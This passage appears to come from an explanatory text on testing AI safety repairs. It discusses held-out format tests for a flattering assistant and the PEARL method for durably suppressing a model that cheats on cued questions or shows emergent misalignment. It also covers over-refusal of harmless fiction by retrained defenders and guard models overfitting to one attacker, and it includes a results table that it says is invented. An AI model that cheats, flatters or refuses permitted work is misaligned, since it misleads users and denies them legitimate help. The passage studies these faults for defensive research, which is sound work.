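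| Obfuscated and label-laden text | no | 15.1% | 6.6% |
| Descriptions and decoys | no | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Unicode attacks and new floods of text | no | 25.4% | 20.2% |

The retraining worked very well on new kinds of sentence and hardly at all on attacks that use unusual characters or floods of text. A single average over the nine held-out families would have hidden this difference. The training included a family of character-level attacks, but training on that family alone lowered its success rate by only 5.8 percentage points and raised the success rate of the new floods by 6.2 points. Retraining on one kind of leak can therefore make another kind worse, which is a reason to retest formats that showed no leaks before.

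This suggests that in a format search, a correction learned from letters might carry over to play scenes but not to Morse code. The evidence is only suggestive, because resisting injected text is a different task from withholding praise.

### PEARL and suppression that lasts

Developers may also want a repair to survive later training. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced a method called PEARL in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They compared ways of suppressing a known behaviour, then trained the models further to see whether it returned.

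The researchers worked with two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a fault. One cheated on multiple-choice questions by following a planted cue to a wrong answer. The other, trained on insecure code, showed emergent misalignment.

PEARL is a version of GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. It starts from the idea that ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that has begun badly may carry on badly. Ordinary GRPO does little about this, because once the model mostly behaves, it rarely produces a bad beginning to learn from. PEARL supplies them:

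1. Sample 50 replies to each prompt from the faulty model, and store those that show the behaviour.
2. If useful, fine-tune the model briefly on good replies.
3. Have the model answer each prompt several times from the start. Also cut stored bad replies at random points and have the model continue them.
4. Reward only the text the model adds, and compare it only with other continuations from the same starting point.

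The program might force the assistant's comment to begin "A brilliant and highly" and reward the assistant for turning it into a measured assessment.

The baselines included supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, gradient ascent (which trains the model to make the bad replies less probable) and Prefix-SFT. Prefix-SFT uses the same broken-off replies as PEARL but follows each with a fixed corrective sentence and a model answer. He and colleagues then applied two kinds of reactivation. Type 1 trains the repaired model again on the data that caused the fault, and Type 2 trains it on 6,000 harmless mathematics and coding problems. These are the rates of bad behaviour for GPT-OSS-20B:

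| Model and stage | Supervised | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating model, after suppression | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Then 2,000 examples of cheating | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
| Or 6,000 harmless problems | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Insecure-code model, after suppression | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Then 18,000 examples of insecure code | 14.8% | 6.3% | 1.7% |

Harmless training nearly doubled the cheating rate after supervised suppression, but it did not revive the other model's misalignment. PEARL was not always the most durable method, since supervised fine-tuning held up better against 2,000 examples of cheating on the smaller Qwen3-4B. PEARL also uses up to three times as many samples as GRPO. With equal samples, the insecure-code model's rate after 18,000 examples was 1.5% for GRPO and 0.12% for PEARL, so the extra samples explain only part of PEARL's advantage.

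Testing a repair immediately is not enough to show whether it will last. On 48 further questions, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time just after suppression with Prefix-SFT and 1.6% with PEARL. After training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, the rates were 12.5% with Prefix-SFT and 2.0% with PEARL.

However, these experiments test durability under further training, not under changes of format. The cheating model's cues came in four families, some of which were themselves formats, such as a Python function or a metadata record, but all four appeared in both the suppression data and the test. He and colleagues tested the insecure-code model on new questions but did not vary the answer format. Their results therefore can't show whether PEARL's repairs extend to unfamiliar formats. Holding out one family of cues, or adding the Python template to the insecure-code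 questions, would test this directly.

### A held-out test for the assistant

Suppose the assistant flatters users in many formats. The developers could test a repair as follows:

1. Before retraining, measure the leak rate in each genre, layout and language with new, randomly drawn prompts. A format that never leaked can't show whether a repair reached it.
2. Train only on leaks from explanations laid out as records and letters written in paragraphs. Hold out verse and play scenes completely, and hold out the language axis by keeping every training example in English.
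3. Test the retrained assistant on ideas that appear nowhere in the training data, with the same number of prompts in each group as before.
4. Search the whole format space again with another method. If an archive search found the original leaks, use an attacker model this time, and start it afresh. An attacker trained alongside the assistant may have narrowed to a few habits, so its failures would be weak evidence.

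Red-teamers should also combine formats that appeared only separately in training, such as a letter that contains a record. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that attacks a model resists individually can succeed when combined, because safety training didn't cover the combination.

The table gives invented results for two possible outcomes. The middle four rows use 300 new prompts each, and the fresh search tries ten variants of each of 100 requests.

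| Test | Before | Real repair | Narrowed leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 400 leaking prompts, sent again | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| New prompts in the training formats | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| Letters containing records | 32% | 1% | 12% |
| Verse and play scenes | 24% | 2% | 21% |
| Training formats, but in French | 27% | 2% | 25% |
| Fresh search, requests with a leak | 97% | 16% | 91% |

The two outcomes have identical figures in the top two rows, although the second row uses prompts the assistant has never seen. They differ only when the format changes. With a narrowed leak, the leak rate in verse and play scenes falls from 24% to 21%, or from 72 leaks to 63, which could easily be chance. With a real repair, it falls to six leaks in 300, almost as low as in the training formats.

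An ASR of 16% can be consistent with a real repair, because it allows ten tries per request. If each try has a 1.5% to 2% chance of a leak, ten tries produce at least one leak for 14% to 18% of requests. The search has therefore found no format much weaker than the rest. If most of the 16 leaks came from one persona, the developers would have found another format to correct. They should also read the leaks, since a judge that wrongly flags 1% of replies could account for many of them.

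Results may well be mixed. If the leak rate fell in verse but not in French, the developers would need to train on French examples, because the correction would not have carried over to that language.

Holding out a format such as verse leaves the assistant without corrective examples for it. The developers could hold out each genre in turn, retrain each time, and check whether the correction carries over to the missing one. If it usually does, they can train the final assistant on every genre and be more confident that it will also behave well in genres nobody listed. These tests provide evidence about the training method, so the final assistant still needs its own new search.

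### Refusals and overfitting to one attacker

A low rate of a behaviour after retraining doesn't by itself show that the retraining worked, because a model can also avoid the behaviour by refusing to answer or by becoming unable to answer well. In He and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent had the lowest cheating rate of any method, at 0.6%, but the resulting model answered only 0.7% of the questions with planted cues correctly, compared with 48.1% after PEARL.

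Refusals may also depend on format. *CHASE* (2026) trained a defender on prompts from an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, and reports that the defender also resisted other attacks. But it refused too many harmless requests for fiction, role play and games, the same framings that dominate jailbreaks. The paper presents this as a tradeoff for robustness. The model may also have learned to treat a story as a sign of harm, the same kind of shortcut that causes format leaks, except that here it leads the model to refuse harmless requests instead of answering harmful ones.

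A system prompt can also make a model refuse some harmless questions. Samvelyan and colleagues report that the safety prompt they tried on Llama 2 did this, and Meta had already withdrawn that prompt for the same reason.

Refusals can make retraining look more effective than it is. Suppose the assistant flatters users in 24% of its poems, and the only effect of retraining is that it refuses 30% of requests for poems. The share of those requests that produce flattery falls to about 17%, although the poems it still writes are as flattering as before. The developers should therefore report refusals separately and calculate the leak rate from the replies that contain an assessment. They should also check that the assistant still gives praise when it is called for, as in a birthday ode or an opinion on an excellent idea.

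A defence can also overfit to one attacker. *CHASE* points out that several earlier defences were trained and tested on the same family of attacks, which would hide this overfitting. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found signs of it in guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts. One model's score fell from 64.8% on public test prompts to 24.1% on new ones, while the most consistent model's fell by 6.5 percentage points. The public prompts may have been in some models' training data, so the gap could partly reflect memorisation.

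More varied training examples seem to help. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning against a model's own harmful replies lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 36% and 41% with replies from two standard sampling methods, and to 24% with replies from a method designed to find more varied failures. The variety was in the replies rather than the format of the requests. The equivalent for the assistant would be to collect leaks from several searches with different attacker models, and to limit how many examples come from any one format or attacker.
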